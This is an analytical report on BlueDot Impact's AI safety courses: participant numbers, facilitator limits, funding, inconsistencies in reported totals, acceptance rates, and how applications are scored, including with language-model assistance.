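# BlueDot Impact's growth: participant numbers, acceptance rates, and the choice between selectivity and reach

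## How the courses began and how they grew

BlueDot Impact is a nonprofit that runs free online courses on AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. AI safety aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, and AI governance is the part of it that deals with law, policy and institutions. Biosecurity aims to prevent and contain pandemics, including deliberate ones. The organisation grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021 and is now headquartered in San Francisco. (BlueDot, the Canadian company that tracks infectious diseases, is a separate organisation.) By late 2026, BlueDot Impact had trained more than 10,000 people, raised $71M and grown to a staff of 20, according to its *About us* page.

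Most of the courses are taught in cohorts, more like a university seminar than a set of recorded lectures. Each week participants read set material on their own for two to three hours, then join a live two-hour video discussion in a group of about eight, led by a facilitator with a background in the subject. Many rounds have ended with participants spending about four weeks on a project of their own. The reading lists are public, so anyone can work through them alone, but a cohort adds a weekly deadline and people to discuss the material with. Many participants in the 2021 round counted the deadline among the main benefits.

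The format is hard to expand because every eight or so participants need a facilitator at a fixed hour each week, and someone has to find an hour that suits all of them. Much of BlueDot's growth has come from making it easier to provide facilitators and schedule groups.

### The first rounds

In late 2020, the only regular activity in Cambridge for people interested in AI safety was a discussion group for papers and blog posts. Newcomers had no way to catch up and tended to leave, while people who already knew the field learned little. Dewi Erwan, now BlueDot's chief executive, worked on the problem through Effective Altruism Cambridge, a local group of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. That November he discussed it with the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, who offered to put together a curriculum.

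Ten leaders of local AI safety groups from around the world tested it between January and March 2021. They met for seven weeks in two cohorts of five, one under Ngo and the other under Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher. The organisers chose group leaders because they wanted people who could facilitate later rounds.

Applications for the second round opened in late May 2021. Erwan expected about 50, but more than 250 people applied (Erwan's totals vary between 258 and 268), perhaps partly because lockdowns had made online programmes attractive. Effective Altruism Cambridge accepted 168 applicants and found 28 facilitators. The course began in mid-July and ran for seven weeks, followed by an optional four-week project. It had 90-minute discussions and offered a short governance curriculum in place of the last three weeks of technical material. About 120 participants attended at least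 three quarters of the discussions. Some cohorts thrived, while a few lost all their participants. Erwan later wrote a long list of mistakes, the first of which was organising the round without a proper team.

The next alignment course, in 2022, drew 450 applications, and the organisers made 342 offers. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend.) The course cost £440 per student to run, or about £150,000 in total if every offer is counted as a student. BlueDot's timeline lists 400 participants for its first AI safety course of 2022, which is more than the number of offers. The organisers had also planned a governance track, which may explain the difference.

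The courses were one activity of a student-centred local group until August 2022, when the people who ran them set up BlueDot Impact as a separate organisation. BlueDot Impact said at the time that the move would let them work only on the courses. The same team had also run a course on alternative proteins (substitutes for conventional animal products). In 2023 the team redesigned the alignment course, built a new one on AI governance and piloted a third on pandemics with 100 medical, public health and biology professionals.

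### What limited the number of places

The main limit on growth was a shortage of facilitators. The team did no marketing until 2023 and still had more suitable applicants than it could seat. In the summer of 2021, five of the 28 facilitators led two cohorts each, for a total of 33 cohorts of about five people, and the organisers could accept only as many applicants as those cohorts would hold. They did not set especially high requirements for facilitators. By their own rough classification, only four of the 28 had a doctorate in machine learning or worked in it professionally. In 2022 the team was still sending last-minute messages to acquaintances, asking whether they or anyone they knew could lead a cohort.

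In response, BlueDot Impact began hiring Teaching Fellows around the start of 2024, with leading cohorts as their main job. Each Fellow leads five to ten cohorts on a short-term contract, working between half-time and full-time. Candidates lead a mock discussion before BlueDot hires them. Effective Altruism New Zealand's advertisement *Teaching Fellow, AI Alignment* offered 16 weeks of remote work, with the possibility of a year-round post because BlueDot planned to run its courses back to back. A Fellow with ten cohorts of eight can teach 80 people at a time, nearly half as many as took part in the whole summer 2021 round.

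Giving one facilitator several groups saved BlueDot some money, but the main benefit was having fewer people to recruit. At the rates in *Why facilitate?*, from AI Safety Fundamentals (the name under which BlueDot's AI safety courses then ran), a facilitator earned £1,180 for one group and £9,640 for ten. Ten facilitators with one group each would have earned £11,800 in total. The £2,160 difference is the training fee for the nine extra people, whom BlueDot would also have had to find.

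BlueDot believes discussions improved as a result, because Fellows get more training and far more practice, but it has published no comparison of cohorts under the two arrangements. Its later advertisement for the role, *Facilitator*, emphasises expertise, asking for relevant work experience and knowledge well beyond the curriculum. It offers $250 a session, well over double the earlier £80.

The supply of facilitators has remained a constraint as the courses have grown. A 2026 recruiter's notice, Jack and Jill's *Course Operations Lead at BlueDot Impact*, describes a plan to go from 3,000 participants a year to more than 10,000 with at least 40 active facilitators. In groups of eight, 10,000 participants would make 1,250 cohorts, so 40 facilitators would each have to lead about 31 a year. They could do this only by leading several cohorts at a time or teaching short courses one after another.

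Reading applications was the second drain on staff time. In 2022 it took two staff members two weeks. By the March 2024 alignment round there were over a thousand applications, and *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) describes how the team handled them. Staff had previously scored each applicant by hand on several criteria and then made a decision. A pilot suggested that an AI system could score applicants as accurately as people if the criteria were clear enough, so BlueDot used AI for the scoring. A person still decided every case, and the reading still took several exhausting days. BlueDot sent all decisions within nine days of the deadline, whereas applicants to earlier rounds had sometimes waited more than two weeks. The 2026 notice calls for someone who can clear more than 100 applications a day, so human judgement evidently remained part of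 the process.

The organisers then had to collect everyone's free hours, form cohorts, send invitations, and move people who could no longer make their slot. In 2022 this took one person three months of full-time work. The tools were makeshift, and the free scheduling website Erwan used in 2021 failed badly for anyone outside the British time zone. At the start of 2023, it still took a staff member five to ten minutes to move one participant to another cohort.

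That last task is the clearest example of how automation helped. During the March 2024 round, participants asked to switch cohorts 1,052 times. At the old rate, those requests would have taken between 90 and 175 hours of staff time. Software handled 85% of them. The remaining 15%, about 160 requests, came from people whom none of the available sessions suited, and Jones found these requests especially tiring to resolve.

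Some of the software failed. The website that held the course materials lost some participants' written exercises, and problems with the site were the most common complaint in the final survey, appearing in 16% of responses. At one point automatic switching broke down, and staff again received a large number of requests. A new feature meant to remove anyone who missed two sessions in a row also removed people who hadn't, and participants wrote in to ask why. Over the round, the core team dealt with about 300 requests by email and 250 on the messaging service Slack. But having more cohorts made it easier for participants who missed a session to find another, and for staff to close a shrinking group and place its members elsewhere.

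In 2024 BlueDot estimated that the logistics of a course took about a fifth of one full-time post, down sharply from three months of full-time work. This probably overstates the fall, as people were still doing a good deal of the work. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Course Operations Specialist* advertised a full-time job running its main AI safety courses from January to May 2025. The two figures can both be right if the specialist looked after several courses at once, or if the estimate left out the support queries, certificates and coordination of contractors that the job included.

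Automation let BlueDot Impact run courses more often. Looking back on 2023, BlueDot reported that it could launch a course every month without adding staff, instead of every four to five months. According to its own timeline, however, monthly courses started only in 2025. In 2024, rounds began in March, April and June.

The courses also became shorter. They used to last two to three months at about five hours a week, or 40 to 65 hours in total. Most now take 25 or 30 hours, and participants can choose between five weeks part-time and five intensive days. Part of the reduction comes from splitting off the project, which is now a separate 30-hour course for technical AI safety. A facilitator who once spent two to three months with one cohort can now lead two or three cohorts in that time. But each participant gets roughly half as much teaching, so the number of participants has grown faster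 than the amount of teaching.

*The Future of AI*, a two-hour introduction that people take alone at their own pace, needs no facilitators. In a 2025 job advertisement, BlueDot Impact set a target of about 100,000 people a year for this course by 2027, about ten times the number it hopes to put through courses with live discussion each year.

### Grants, staff and the move to San Francisco

Participants pay nothing. In 2024 BlueDot considered charging them, partly to find out how much they valued the courses, and asked applicants what they would pay. The most they would pay ranged from $85 to $2,000. Several of the strongest candidates said any price would keep them away, and Jones noticed this most among civil servants and students. BlueDot kept the courses free, which left it dependent on grants.

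Nearly all the money that can be traced came from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. It had supported the work since June 2022, shortly before BlueDot became a separate organisation. In 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £300,000 (about $389,000 at the time) for BlueDot to spend as it saw fit. In August 2024 it followed with £3,867,018 (just under $5M) over two years.

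That second grant later shrank to $2,468,511, according to the funder's revised text, which survives in Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)*. The text dates the change to February 2025 but gives no reason for it. BlueDot's timeline still lists $5M for 2024, which matches the original award and is about twice the revised one.

Within months of the cut, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to BlueDot of $25,649,888 over three years, according to Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of the money Open Philanthropy distributed. BlueDot dates this grant to July 2025. It works out at about $8.5M a year, compared with $2.5M a year under the 2024 grant as first announced and $1.25M after the cut. BlueDot then put its total from Open Philanthropy at $35M. The three grants above add up to $31M, or $28.5M if the 2024 grant is counted at its reduced amount, so the total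 must include other awards.

BlueDot's total money raised rose from $35M to $71M during 2026. BlueDot does not name a donor for the additional $36M. Coefficient Giving is the most likely source, given its past funding of BlueDot, but the evidence is thin. In a directory of AI safety funders, the charitable funding platform Manifund cites Coefficient's donations to BlueDot as an example of money that its table may count twice. Manifund gives no amount or date for these donations, and could equally mean the 2025 grant.

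Some of this money went to grants rather than teaching. By late 2026, BlueDot had awarded $12.6M to people changing careers or starting projects. A year earlier, it had opened a $1M fund alongside a new course on strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and it reported having paid out $130,000 to new ventures so far. AGI means AI that can do most of what people can do.

BlueDot was already training thousands of people a year in 2025, when it had four full-time employees. It had five that autumn, and its staff then grew quickly. BlueDot Impact's *Head of Operations*, a job advertisement from shortly afterwards, describes staff doubling from four to eight in four months and a plan to pass 25 within a year. BlueDot reached 20 by late 2026 and now intends to have 50 within another 12 months.

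The large growth in participants came before the large growth in staff, and the newer employees mostly work on things other than the courses. Of the 20 people on BlueDot's current staff list, seven work on courses. Others run grants and in-person programmes, or work on "talent investing".

The move to San Francisco was part of the same change. BlueDot moved from Cambridge to London in 2023, announced an American expansion in 2025 and moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026. It now has a campus there for full-time programmes, which BlueDot Impact's *Programs* lists. One is a week for people who want to try founding an organisation together, with up to $200,000 in funding on offer. Another is an eight-week fellowship for people who have already decided to work on AI full-time. The fellowship next runs from 1 February to 26 March 2027, and BlueDot pays for the fellows' flights, housing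 and food.

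## What the participant figures count

BlueDot says it has trained more than 10,000 people but doesn't define "trained". The figure could include everyone offered a place, everyone who attended a discussion, or only those who stayed to the end of a course, and these groups differ a lot in size.

The summer 2021 round had over 250 applicants and accepted 168. About 120 attended regularly, and 83 had returned the feedback form by mid-November. The round therefore had 168 participants if everyone accepted counts, or about 120 if only regular attenders do. The satisfaction scores the organisers reported, such as an average of 8.5 out of 10 for willingness to recommend the course, come from about half of those accepted. People who had stopped attending were probably less likely to reply.

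### How many people attend and finish

Until late 2023, BlueDot had only a rough idea of who attended. Facilitators of the 2022 alignment course could report attendance on a form after each session, but they mostly ignored it, according to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course*. By the end of 2023, BlueDot had built a video-call system that recorded who joined.

The best-documented round is the alignment course of March 2024. Of the participants who had confirmed their place, 93% attended the icebreaker session. Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, reports that 74% attended the last session of the learning phase, the weeks of reading and discussion. Attendance fell to 54% at the first project session and 39% at the last, and 36% submitted a project.

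BlueDot caused part of that 20-point drop between one session and the next by reshuffling the cohorts for the project phase. People faced a new group at a new time, and both participants and facilitators complained. Attendance also understates how many people were working on projects, because some preferred to work alone or to meet their facilitator one to one.

For the June 2024 round, BlueDot kept cohorts together, supplied templates and sample projects, and had participants set weekly goals. Half of the participants completed a project. BlueDot thought these changes were responsible for the completion rate but could not tell which had mattered. The share of all participants who submitted a project that BlueDot rated high-quality rose from 15% to 28%.

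| Round | Attended the last learning session | Submitted a project |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, early 2023 | 44% (estimate) | 17% |
| Pandemics, October 2023 | 62% | 25% |
| Alignment, March 2024 | 74% (later given as 71%) | 36% |
| Alignment, June 2024 | 67% | 50% |

In its review of the June round, BlueDot Impact says that 67% attended session 8, down from 71% in March 2024, but Jones had reported 54% for session 8 in March. The June course had an extra week, so its session 8 was the last learning session, while March's was the first project session. The 71% is therefore probably a revised figure for March's last learning session. BlueDot does not explain why the figure fell from 74%.

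Jones also compares March's attendance with completion rates of 2–15% for eight-week online courses and 1–8% for twelve-week ones. BlueDot's rate is far higher, but the comparison overstates its advantage. Open online courses typically count anyone who enrols, while BlueDot's participants had written an application, been selected and agreed to a fixed weekly hour. Attending the last discussion is also easier than completing a course.

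BlueDot's certificate requirement was the closest thing to a completion rule in that round. Jones explains that participants earned a certificate by attending almost all the learning sessions, or by attending most of them and submitting a project of at least moderate quality. He does not say how many people qualified.

Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, gives an average drop-out rate of 17% for the round but doesn't define dropping out. The rate may count only people who withdrew or whom BlueDot removed. It cannot include everyone who had stopped attending, since 26% of participants missed the last learning session and 61% missed the last project session. About 30% missed no more than one session.

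Even within this one round, the percentages seem to have different bases. Professionals attended 7.6 sessions on average, or 8.5 excluding those who never came, which implies that about 11% never came. The same calculation for undergraduates (5.9 and 7.6 sessions) gives 22%. Both figures are higher than the 7% of confirmed participants who missed the icebreaker. The averages may include people who accepted a place but never confirmed it, or they may leave out the icebreaker.

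There appear to be no published attendance or completion rates for 2025 or 2026. The 2024 rates are a poor guide to those years because the courses have changed so much. A course that lasts five days or five weeks gives people less time to drop out than one that lasts three months, and the project is now a separate course.

### What "trained" seems to mean

BlueDot Impact uses "trained", "graduated" and "alumni" almost interchangeably. In March 2024 it reported that over 2,000 people had graduated from its AI safety courses. Three months later, its fundraising document, *Case for Support*, gave 2,000 as the number it had trained. A job advertisement from about the same time, *AI Safety Specialist*, gave 2,500 as the number it had "supported" to learn. In 2026 BlueDot told applicants they would join a community of more than 8,000, and *The Future of AI*, the page for its self-paced introduction,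 listed employers of its "8,000+ alumni".

BlueDot Impact's analysis of its 2022 alignment course counts all 342 people who were offered a place as participants and alumni, because BlueDot had no reliable attendance records with which to narrow the group. The analysis also uses 342 as the denominator for the share of graduates working in the field, so a "graduate" is not necessarily someone who finished the course.

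BlueDot Impact's clearest wording is from late 2026, when it said that over 10,000 people "have taken" its cohort-based courses. This most naturally reads as a count of people accepted onto a course, whether or not they finished it. If the rates from the two 2024 alignment rounds applied to all 10,000, roughly 6,700 to 7,400 would have reached the last discussion and 3,600 to 5,000 would have submitted a project. These ranges are only illustrative, since many of the 10,000 took other courses, some of which had no project.

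Taken literally, "cohort-based" excludes people who worked through the self-paced course *The Future of AI* alone. But BlueDot has used "train" to include them. BlueDot Impact's *(Senior) AI Governance Specialist*, a job advertisement from mid-2025, sets out the plan to "train" about 100,000 people a year through that course. Even a tenth of that target would have added 10,000 people in a year, as many as BlueDot's total since it began. So either the total excludes these people or very few have taken the course.

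It is less clear how BlueDot counts people who take more than one course. BlueDot now advises most newcomers to start with AGI Strategy and then specialise, and it offers the technical project separately. Someone who would have taken one long course in 2024 might now take three short ones. BlueDot gives its totals in "people", which suggests that it counts each person once, but it does not say that it removes repeats. If it counts enrolments and a quarter of its participants have taken a second course, 10,000 enrolments would represent 8,000 people.

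### The reported totals

BlueDot has published both yearly figures and running totals. Some of its pages are undated, so several dates below are estimates based on other details, such as an application deadline.

| Date of statement | Period | Wording | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 2022 | "400 participants" | BlueDot timeline |
| June 2024 | 2023 | "trained 800 individuals" | BlueDot fundraising document |
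| Late 2026 | 2023 | "Trained 900" | BlueDot timeline |
| Late 2026 | 2024 | "Trained 3,500" | BlueDot timeline |
| March 2024 | Since 2022 | "over 2,000 people have graduated" | BlueDot impact report |
| June 2024 | To date | "trained 2,000 people from 120 countries" | BlueDot fundraising document |
| About June 2024 | Past two years | "supported 2,500 people to learn" | BlueDot job advertisement |
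| 2025 | Since 2022 | "trained ~5,000 people" | BlueDot job advertisement |
| 2025 | In total | "trained ~5,000 people" | BlueDot blog post |
| Mid-2025 | Since 2022 | "trained over 5,000 people" | BlueDot job advertisement |
| About the end of 2025 | Since 2022 | "trained over 6,000 people" | BlueDot job advertisement |
| Probably 2026 | Since 2022 | "trained over 5,000 professionals worldwide" | BlueDot website summary |
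| 2026 | Not stated | "trained over 7,000 people" | BlueDot profile on a jobs site |
| 2026 | Not stated | "an 8,000+ (and growing!) community" | BlueDot blog post |
| 2026 | Not stated | "Our 8,000+ alumni" | BlueDot self-paced course page |
| Late 2026 | Not stated | "10,000+ alumni" | BlueDot homepage |
| Late 2026 | Not stated | "Over 10,000 people have taken them" | BlueDot About page |

The timeline's "Trained 3,500" could mean the number trained during 2024 or the total trained by the end of that year. The yearly reading fits better because in June 2024, BlueDot Impact put the number trained in 2023 at 800 and expected about 3,000 in 2024, both close to the timeline's figures. The 100 people on the 2023 pandemics pilot could account for the difference between 800 and the timeline's 900, though BlueDot does not say so.

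### Where the totals disagree

The 2022 figure of 400 participants is 58 more than the alignment course's 342 offers, and the governance track would have needed only seven or eight cohorts of eight to supply the difference. *AI Governance Course*, which announced that track, describes an 11-week programme of readings, discussions and a project, but doesn't give the number of places. If the 400 counts only people who took part, the governance track must have been larger, because some of the 342 probably declined their offers or never turned up.

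The gap at the end of 2023 is more serious. Adding 400 and 900 gives 1,300 people, yet in March 2024 BlueDot reported more than 2,000 graduates of its AI safety courses alone. The 178 people from the two 2021 rounds would not close the gap, and the report counts only graduates "since 2022". The timeline's entry for 2022 covers one course, so the sum could omit a later course that year. But that later course would have needed about 700 participants, twice the number of offers for a course whose logistics had already taken one person three months.

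BlueDot may also have counted people who had only just started, since the March 2024 alignment round was about two weeks old when the report came out. That round alone could account for all 700 only if BlueDot had accepted roughly two thirds of the thousand or so applicants, and Jones gives an acceptance rate of 63% even for applicants from the online forum LessWrong, one of the best sources. Several of these explanations together might account for the 700, but no source settles the question.

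A total of 2,000 by June 2024 is easier to believe, since it requires only 700 more people in the first half of that year. But it leaves 2,800 for the second half, which is seven rounds at the 400 students per round that BlueDot used in its fundraising. That would have been a very fast expansion, though the figure of 2,500 in the job advertisement would make the expansion somewhat less abrupt.

The timeline adds up to 4,800 participants by the end of 2024, which fits the "~5,000" given in 2025. That leaves about 5,200 for 2025 and 2026, or roughly 2,600 a year. The largest jump in yearly numbers came in 2024, and the average since then has been lower, even though BlueDot began launching courses every month in 2025. The forecast of about 5,000 people for 2025 was clearly too high. BlueDot Impact's 2026 job advert, *Course Operations Lead*, gives 3,000 participants a year as the starting point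 for further growth, which is close to the average.

The split of the 5,200 between the two years is less clear. If the figure of 6,000 was up to date when BlueDot used it around the end of 2025, BlueDot trained only about 1,200 people that year, a third of the number for 2024, and about 4,000 in 2026. But BlueDot does not update all its totals at the same time. It advertised a total of 6,000 before the planned opening of its San Francisco office in early 2026, yet its website summary mentions that office and still has "over 5,000". The low figure for 2025 may therefore come from an outdated total in a job advertisement rather than a drop in participants.

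BlueDot Impact's participant total probably leaves out people who study its materials outside its own courses. In 2024 BlueDot estimated that roughly 100 student groups, including ones at Harvard, Oxford and Stanford, ran their own versions of its courses. If each group had ten people, every round would add about 1,000 participants. BlueDot planned to open its course platform to these groups in 2025, partly to find out who was taking part.

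## Acceptance rates and how applicants are chosen

BlueDot appears to reject a larger share of applicants than it once did. In summer 2021 the organisers accepted 168 of 258 applicants, or 65% (63% if the total was 268). For the 2022 alignment course they made 342 offers from 450 applications, or 76%. By April 2026, BlueDot was rejecting more than half of applicants to AGI Strategy, the course it recommends to most newcomers, according to BlueDot Impact's *Is the AGI strategy course right for you*. It was rejecting about three quarters of applicants to a more specialised course, according to its *Is the Frontier AI Governance course right for you*.

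These rates are for four different courses, and BlueDot does not seem to have published several years of rates for any one of them. The two recent figures are rounder than the early ones and come from blog posts that help people decide whether to apply. BlueDot gives no application numbers for either figure.

### Why a lower rate need not mean a higher bar

An acceptance rate depends on who applies as well as on the standard for admission. Jones found that acceptance rates in the March 2024 alignment round varied widely depending on where applicants had heard of the course. The table covers four sources: the forum LessWrong, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the YouTube channel Rational Animations, and paid LinkedIn advertisements. "Highly engaged" participants missed at most one session. A dash means Jones gives no figure.

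| Source | Accepted | Submitted a high-quality project | Highly engaged | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 63% | 30% | – | – |
| 80,000 Hours | 58% | 16% | – | – |
| Rational Animations | 15% | some | 45% | 9% |
| LinkedIn advertisements | 14% | none | 33% | 33% |
| Whole round | – | 15% | 30% | 17% |

BlueDot did not consider how applicants had heard about the course when it judged their applications, unless they mentioned it in their main answers. Suppose a course receives 100 applications from places like LessWrong and accepts 60% of them. It then advertises on LinkedIn, receives 100 more applications and accepts 14% of those. It has now accepted 74 of 200 applicants, so its acceptance rate has fallen from 60% to 37% even though its standards have not changed.

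Better advertising can raise the acceptance rate. BlueDot used completely different advertisements for the June 2024 round. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that LinkedIn advertising cost £75.83 per application and £227.59 per accepted application, which implies that BlueDot accepted about 33% of these applications, up from 14% in March. The two percentages may not be strictly comparable, because BlueDot weighted the June applications by an "attribution factor". BlueDot had also revised its application form. Even so, the new advertisements seem a more likely cause of the rise than a sudden drop in standards.

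BlueDot says most of the people it rejects from Frontier AI Governance picked the wrong course, rather than being bad candidates. The course does not teach companies how to comply with the EU's AI Act, for instance. BlueDot rejects about 75 of every 100 applicants, so "most" means at least 38 picked the wrong course and at most 62 picked the right one. If the 25 accepted applicants all picked the right course, BlueDot accepted at least 40% of that group.

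BlueDot also encourages people to apply even if they doubt they are suitable. It writes "Not sure you fit? Apply anyway" on the page for its *AGI Strategy* course, which rejects more than half of its applicants. This probably lowers the acceptance rate, though it may also bring in good people who would have ruled themselves out.

Getting in becomes harder when applications grow faster than places, and for years a shortage of facilitators limited the number of places. BlueDot Impact's *Top Mistakes in AI Alignment Course Applications* (2024) gives the hypothetical example of a data scientist who wants to remove bias from credit models. BlueDot would probably accept this person if they had strong technical skills, but it would first give places to people working on catastrophic risks, so the decision would depend partly on how many places were left.

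### How BlueDot judges an application

In 2021 the organisers asked applicants vague, open questions, such as what they would like to learn about AI safety. Some wrote a lot and others wrote a single sentence. The organisers later concluded that their decisions had been inconsistent and that they had probably rejected some good candidates because their answers were short.

By 2024 the procedure was more formal. BlueDot scored each application on several criteria, usually from 1 to 5. A staff member then gave it one of five overall ratings: "strong no", "weak no", "neutral", "weak yes" or "strong yes". After a second look, BlueDot usually accepted the "weak yes" and "strong yes" applicants and some of the "neutral" ones. Applicants rated "neutral" made up a quarter of participants in the March round. Staff rarely relied on an applicant's total score, which according to Jones did not capture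 everything a human reader noticed. They preferred rules that combined particular scores.

BlueDot based most decisions on applicants' answers to three open questions. It slightly favored professionals, slightly disfavored high-school students, and gave undergraduates lower priority. It first limited each answer to four sentences, then raised the limit to seven because applicants felt unable to explain themselves. It stopped asking which university applicants had attended after finding that this did not predict success well.

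BlueDot mainly wanted applicants' answers to give a believable account of how the course would lead to useful work. Of the people it rejected from the June 2024 alignment round, 54% were too vague about this and 35% had misunderstood what the course was for. Only about 10% fell short mainly on skills or achievements, or on how they described them. For an earlier governance round, BlueDot attributes 37% of rejections to vagueness and 32% to misunderstanding. Another 17% of those rejected had plans with too many steps between the course and any work on AI governance, such as a doctorate in environmental policy followed by investment banking and a start-up.

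These percentages describe faults in the applications, which may not be the reasons staff rejected them. For the alignment round, BlueDot had a language model sort the rejected applications into seven categories after staff had decided, then checked random samples. The model put each application in only one category, so an applicant with both a vague plan and weak skills would be counted under just one of those faults.

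By 2026 BlueDot expected AGI Strategy applicants to have a good plan and already be doing something, such as applying for jobs, going to events, writing or building things. They should also have a specific reason to take the course now and expect to act on it within six months. BlueDot uses the effort someone puts into the application to judge how they will behave in a discussion group, and it has rejected people from prestigious institutions who wrote three-word applications.

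BlueDot's new criteria are better evidence of a higher bar than its acceptance rates. In 2024 its examples of strong applicants to the alignment course included a master's student who had read the first few weeks of the curriculum and was still choosing between AI safety and global poverty. That student might struggle to get onto AGI Strategy now, even though it is the introductory course. But BlueDot still says applicants don't need a perfect plan, and outsiders can't see how strictly it applies the new criteria.

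The specialised courses have further requirements. Applicants to Frontier AI Governance must have started engaging with the subject and be able to name a gap in their knowledge that the course would fill. BlueDot treats AGI Strategy as a prerequisite but may still reject people who have completed it, particularly if their main next step is to take another course. Applicants to Technical AI Safety need to understand roughly how language models are trained. BlueDot accepts informal evidence, such as having trained a small neural network or written an explanation of a technical idea. The top 20% of roughly 1,000 applicants to that course were ready to found something, make a large career change or use an unusually influential position.

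BlueDot exaggerates when it now tells AGI Strategy applicants, "We don't care about your CV." In its own blog post, it says only that the CV is not enough by itself. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2026), BlueDot may look up applicants' education and employment on sites such as LinkedIn, and reviewers consider other data about a candidate alongside the scores. One of the three groups BlueDot describes in *Technical AI Safety* is early-career people who are "at a top university or recently graduated".

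### Did the ratings predict who would do well?

In July 2024, Jones compared the March participants' ratings with what they did on the course. At the end, facilitators picked out 11% of the "strong yes" participants as especially promising, compared with 5% of the others. A gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if the two groups were really the same (p = 0.04).

The other two comparisons showed no statistically significant difference. Of the "strong yes" participants, 14% submitted a high-quality project, compared with 12% of the others, and 28% were highly engaged, compared with 30% of the others. Jones concluded that the process identified some strong participants but did not predict project quality or engagement well.

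The one positive result is fairly weak, because with three independent comparisons there is about a 14% chance that at least one will reach the usual 5% threshold by luck. Facilitators also varied considerably in how they used the option to highlight people.

The two null results are also weak, because the groups may have been too small to show a real difference. Jones does not give their sizes, but 100 "strong yes" participants and 300 others would produce a p-value close to 0.04 on the facilitator measure. With groups of that size, the two-point gap in high-quality projects has a margin of error of about eight points, so "strong yes" participants could have been ten points more likely than the others to produce one, or six points less likely.

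A bigger limitation is that Jones could observe only the people BlueDot had accepted, not how the "weak no" and "strong no" applicants would have done. The ratings could therefore be poor at ranking good applicants but still useful for screening out unsuitable ones. The Rational Animations figures mildly support this, since BlueDot accepted only 15% of those applicants and the ones it took had the highest engagement of any source. However, BlueDot was equally selective with the LinkedIn applicants, and a third of those it accepted dropped out.

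The measures of success also favour people with free time. Many of the best-rated participants held senior jobs, and some felt no need for a project because their work already amounted to one. BlueDot couldn't fully assess one national security participant's project because it was confidential. PhD students submitted high-quality projects most often, at 27%, and postdocs and professors least often, at 6%, a gap that probably doesn't reflect how well they understand research. Jones suspects that "strong yes" participants were both keener and busier, and that the two effects cancelled out.

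Another of Jones's comparisons is partly circular because it tests application ratings against a measure that includes them. Jones counted someone as a "strong participant" if they submitted a high-quality project, if a facilitator highlighted them, or if BlueDot rated their application "strong yes". People rated "neutral" made up 25% of the course but only 20% of strong participants, which Jones took as a sign that the ratings had some predictive power.

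But the definition would produce a gap like this even if the ratings were useless, because it automatically counts everyone with a "strong yes" as a strong participant. If 20 of 100 participants had a "strong yes" and 25 a "neutral", and everyone had the same 15% chance of qualifying through a project or a facilitator, all 20 of the "strong yes" group would count, along with 12 of the other 80. About four of those 12 would be "neutral", or about 12% of the 32 strong participants. The actual figure of 20% does not show that the ratings worked, and may mean that "neutral" applicants did rather well.

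Similar problems affect Jones's observation that strong participants write well. Staff had rated many of them highly based on the same written applications, and clear communication was one of the criteria for judging projects, as Jones points out.

Career stage seems to have predicted attendance better than the ratings did. Professionals missed an average of 1.8 scheduled sessions, undergraduates 3.2 and high-school students 3.4. BlueDot had set a very high bar for the high-school students and tried to select for commitment, but they attended only 4.5 sessions on average. A couple of them submitted reasonable projects.

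Country also predicted results, but BlueDot chose not to select applicants by it. Among participants whose country was known, 94% of strong participants came from countries with a GDP per person above $20,000, compared with 81% of the rest. Jones thought that education, free time and internet connections might explain the gap, and that filtering by country would be unfair when BlueDot might be able to address those things directly.

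### The people BlueDot turned away

Jones also looked up some rejected applicants and concluded that BlueDot should probably have accepted them. Their applications had shown strong skills, and their LinkedIn profiles suggested they had since entered AI safety or were seriously trying to. Jones does not say how many people were checked, so readers cannot estimate how common these mistakes were.

A check like this can find only people who kept going after BlueDot rejected them. The rejection may have done little harm to those who had already found work in the field. It would have done more harm to someone who took it as a sign to give up, but that person's profile would show no interest in AI safety, so the rejection would look correct.

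To measure its selection mistakes properly, BlueDot would need to follow up a random sample of rejected applicants, or admit some at random and see how they did. It does not seem to have published either kind of study. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an evaluation specialist's audit of 17 programmes including BlueDot, found that none had published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants.

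### What changed after the test

For the next alignment round, Jones planned to prioritise PhD students, continue to favour professionals, and use writing quality to decide borderline cases. High-school students would have to show more commitment, perhaps by completing the first week's exercises before BlueDot confirmed their places. BlueDot also matched the application questions more closely to its scoring criteria and published advice on how to answer them. It had started revising the form partway through the March applications, and the newer version seemed slightly more accurate, though the numbers were too small to be sure.

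Later in 2024, BlueDot considered admitting only people who were already good at critical thinking, writing and telling good research ideas from bad ones. That would have left too few participants to continue the course in its existing form. The share of participants with high-quality projects nearly doubled in the June round, but BlueDot reorganised the project phase at the same time, so better selection may explain little of the increase.

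BlueDot has used language models to score applications since the March 2024 round. As of October 2026, it starts from a course's goals, works out which skills and experience suggest that someone will succeed, and turns these into numerical criteria. Staff score a random sample of applications by hand to test the criteria. A language model then scores the incoming applications, and staff check some of its scores at random. A person makes every decision, and BlueDot has a system for flagging people who score badly but might suit the course. Applicants may also have a legal right to request a human review of the scoring.

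Jones admitted in 2024 that BlueDot had not rigorously tested its safeguards against bias. The accepted applicants BlueDot interviewed were generally surprised that staff were involved in selection, and most had assumed it was fully automatic.

BlueDot judges the model by whether its scores match those of human readers. This tests whether the model can copy their judgement, but not whether that judgement is good, and the March 2024 results give little reason to be confident that it is. BlueDot has apparently not published a repeat of Jones's analysis for any later round. Jones suggested using machine learning to find which parts of an application predicted good results, and having reviewers compare applications instead of scoring each alone. BlueDot has not reported whether it tried either.

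BlueDot is under strong pressure to automate further. The job in Jack and Jill's 2026 notice also includes building systems to replace the manual clearing of applications. At 100 applications a day, a reviewer has less than five minutes for each one. If BlueDot reached its goal of 10,000 participants a year while still rejecting more than half of applicants, it would receive over 20,000 applications, which would take one person more than 200 working days at that pace.

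## What is gained and lost by admitting more people

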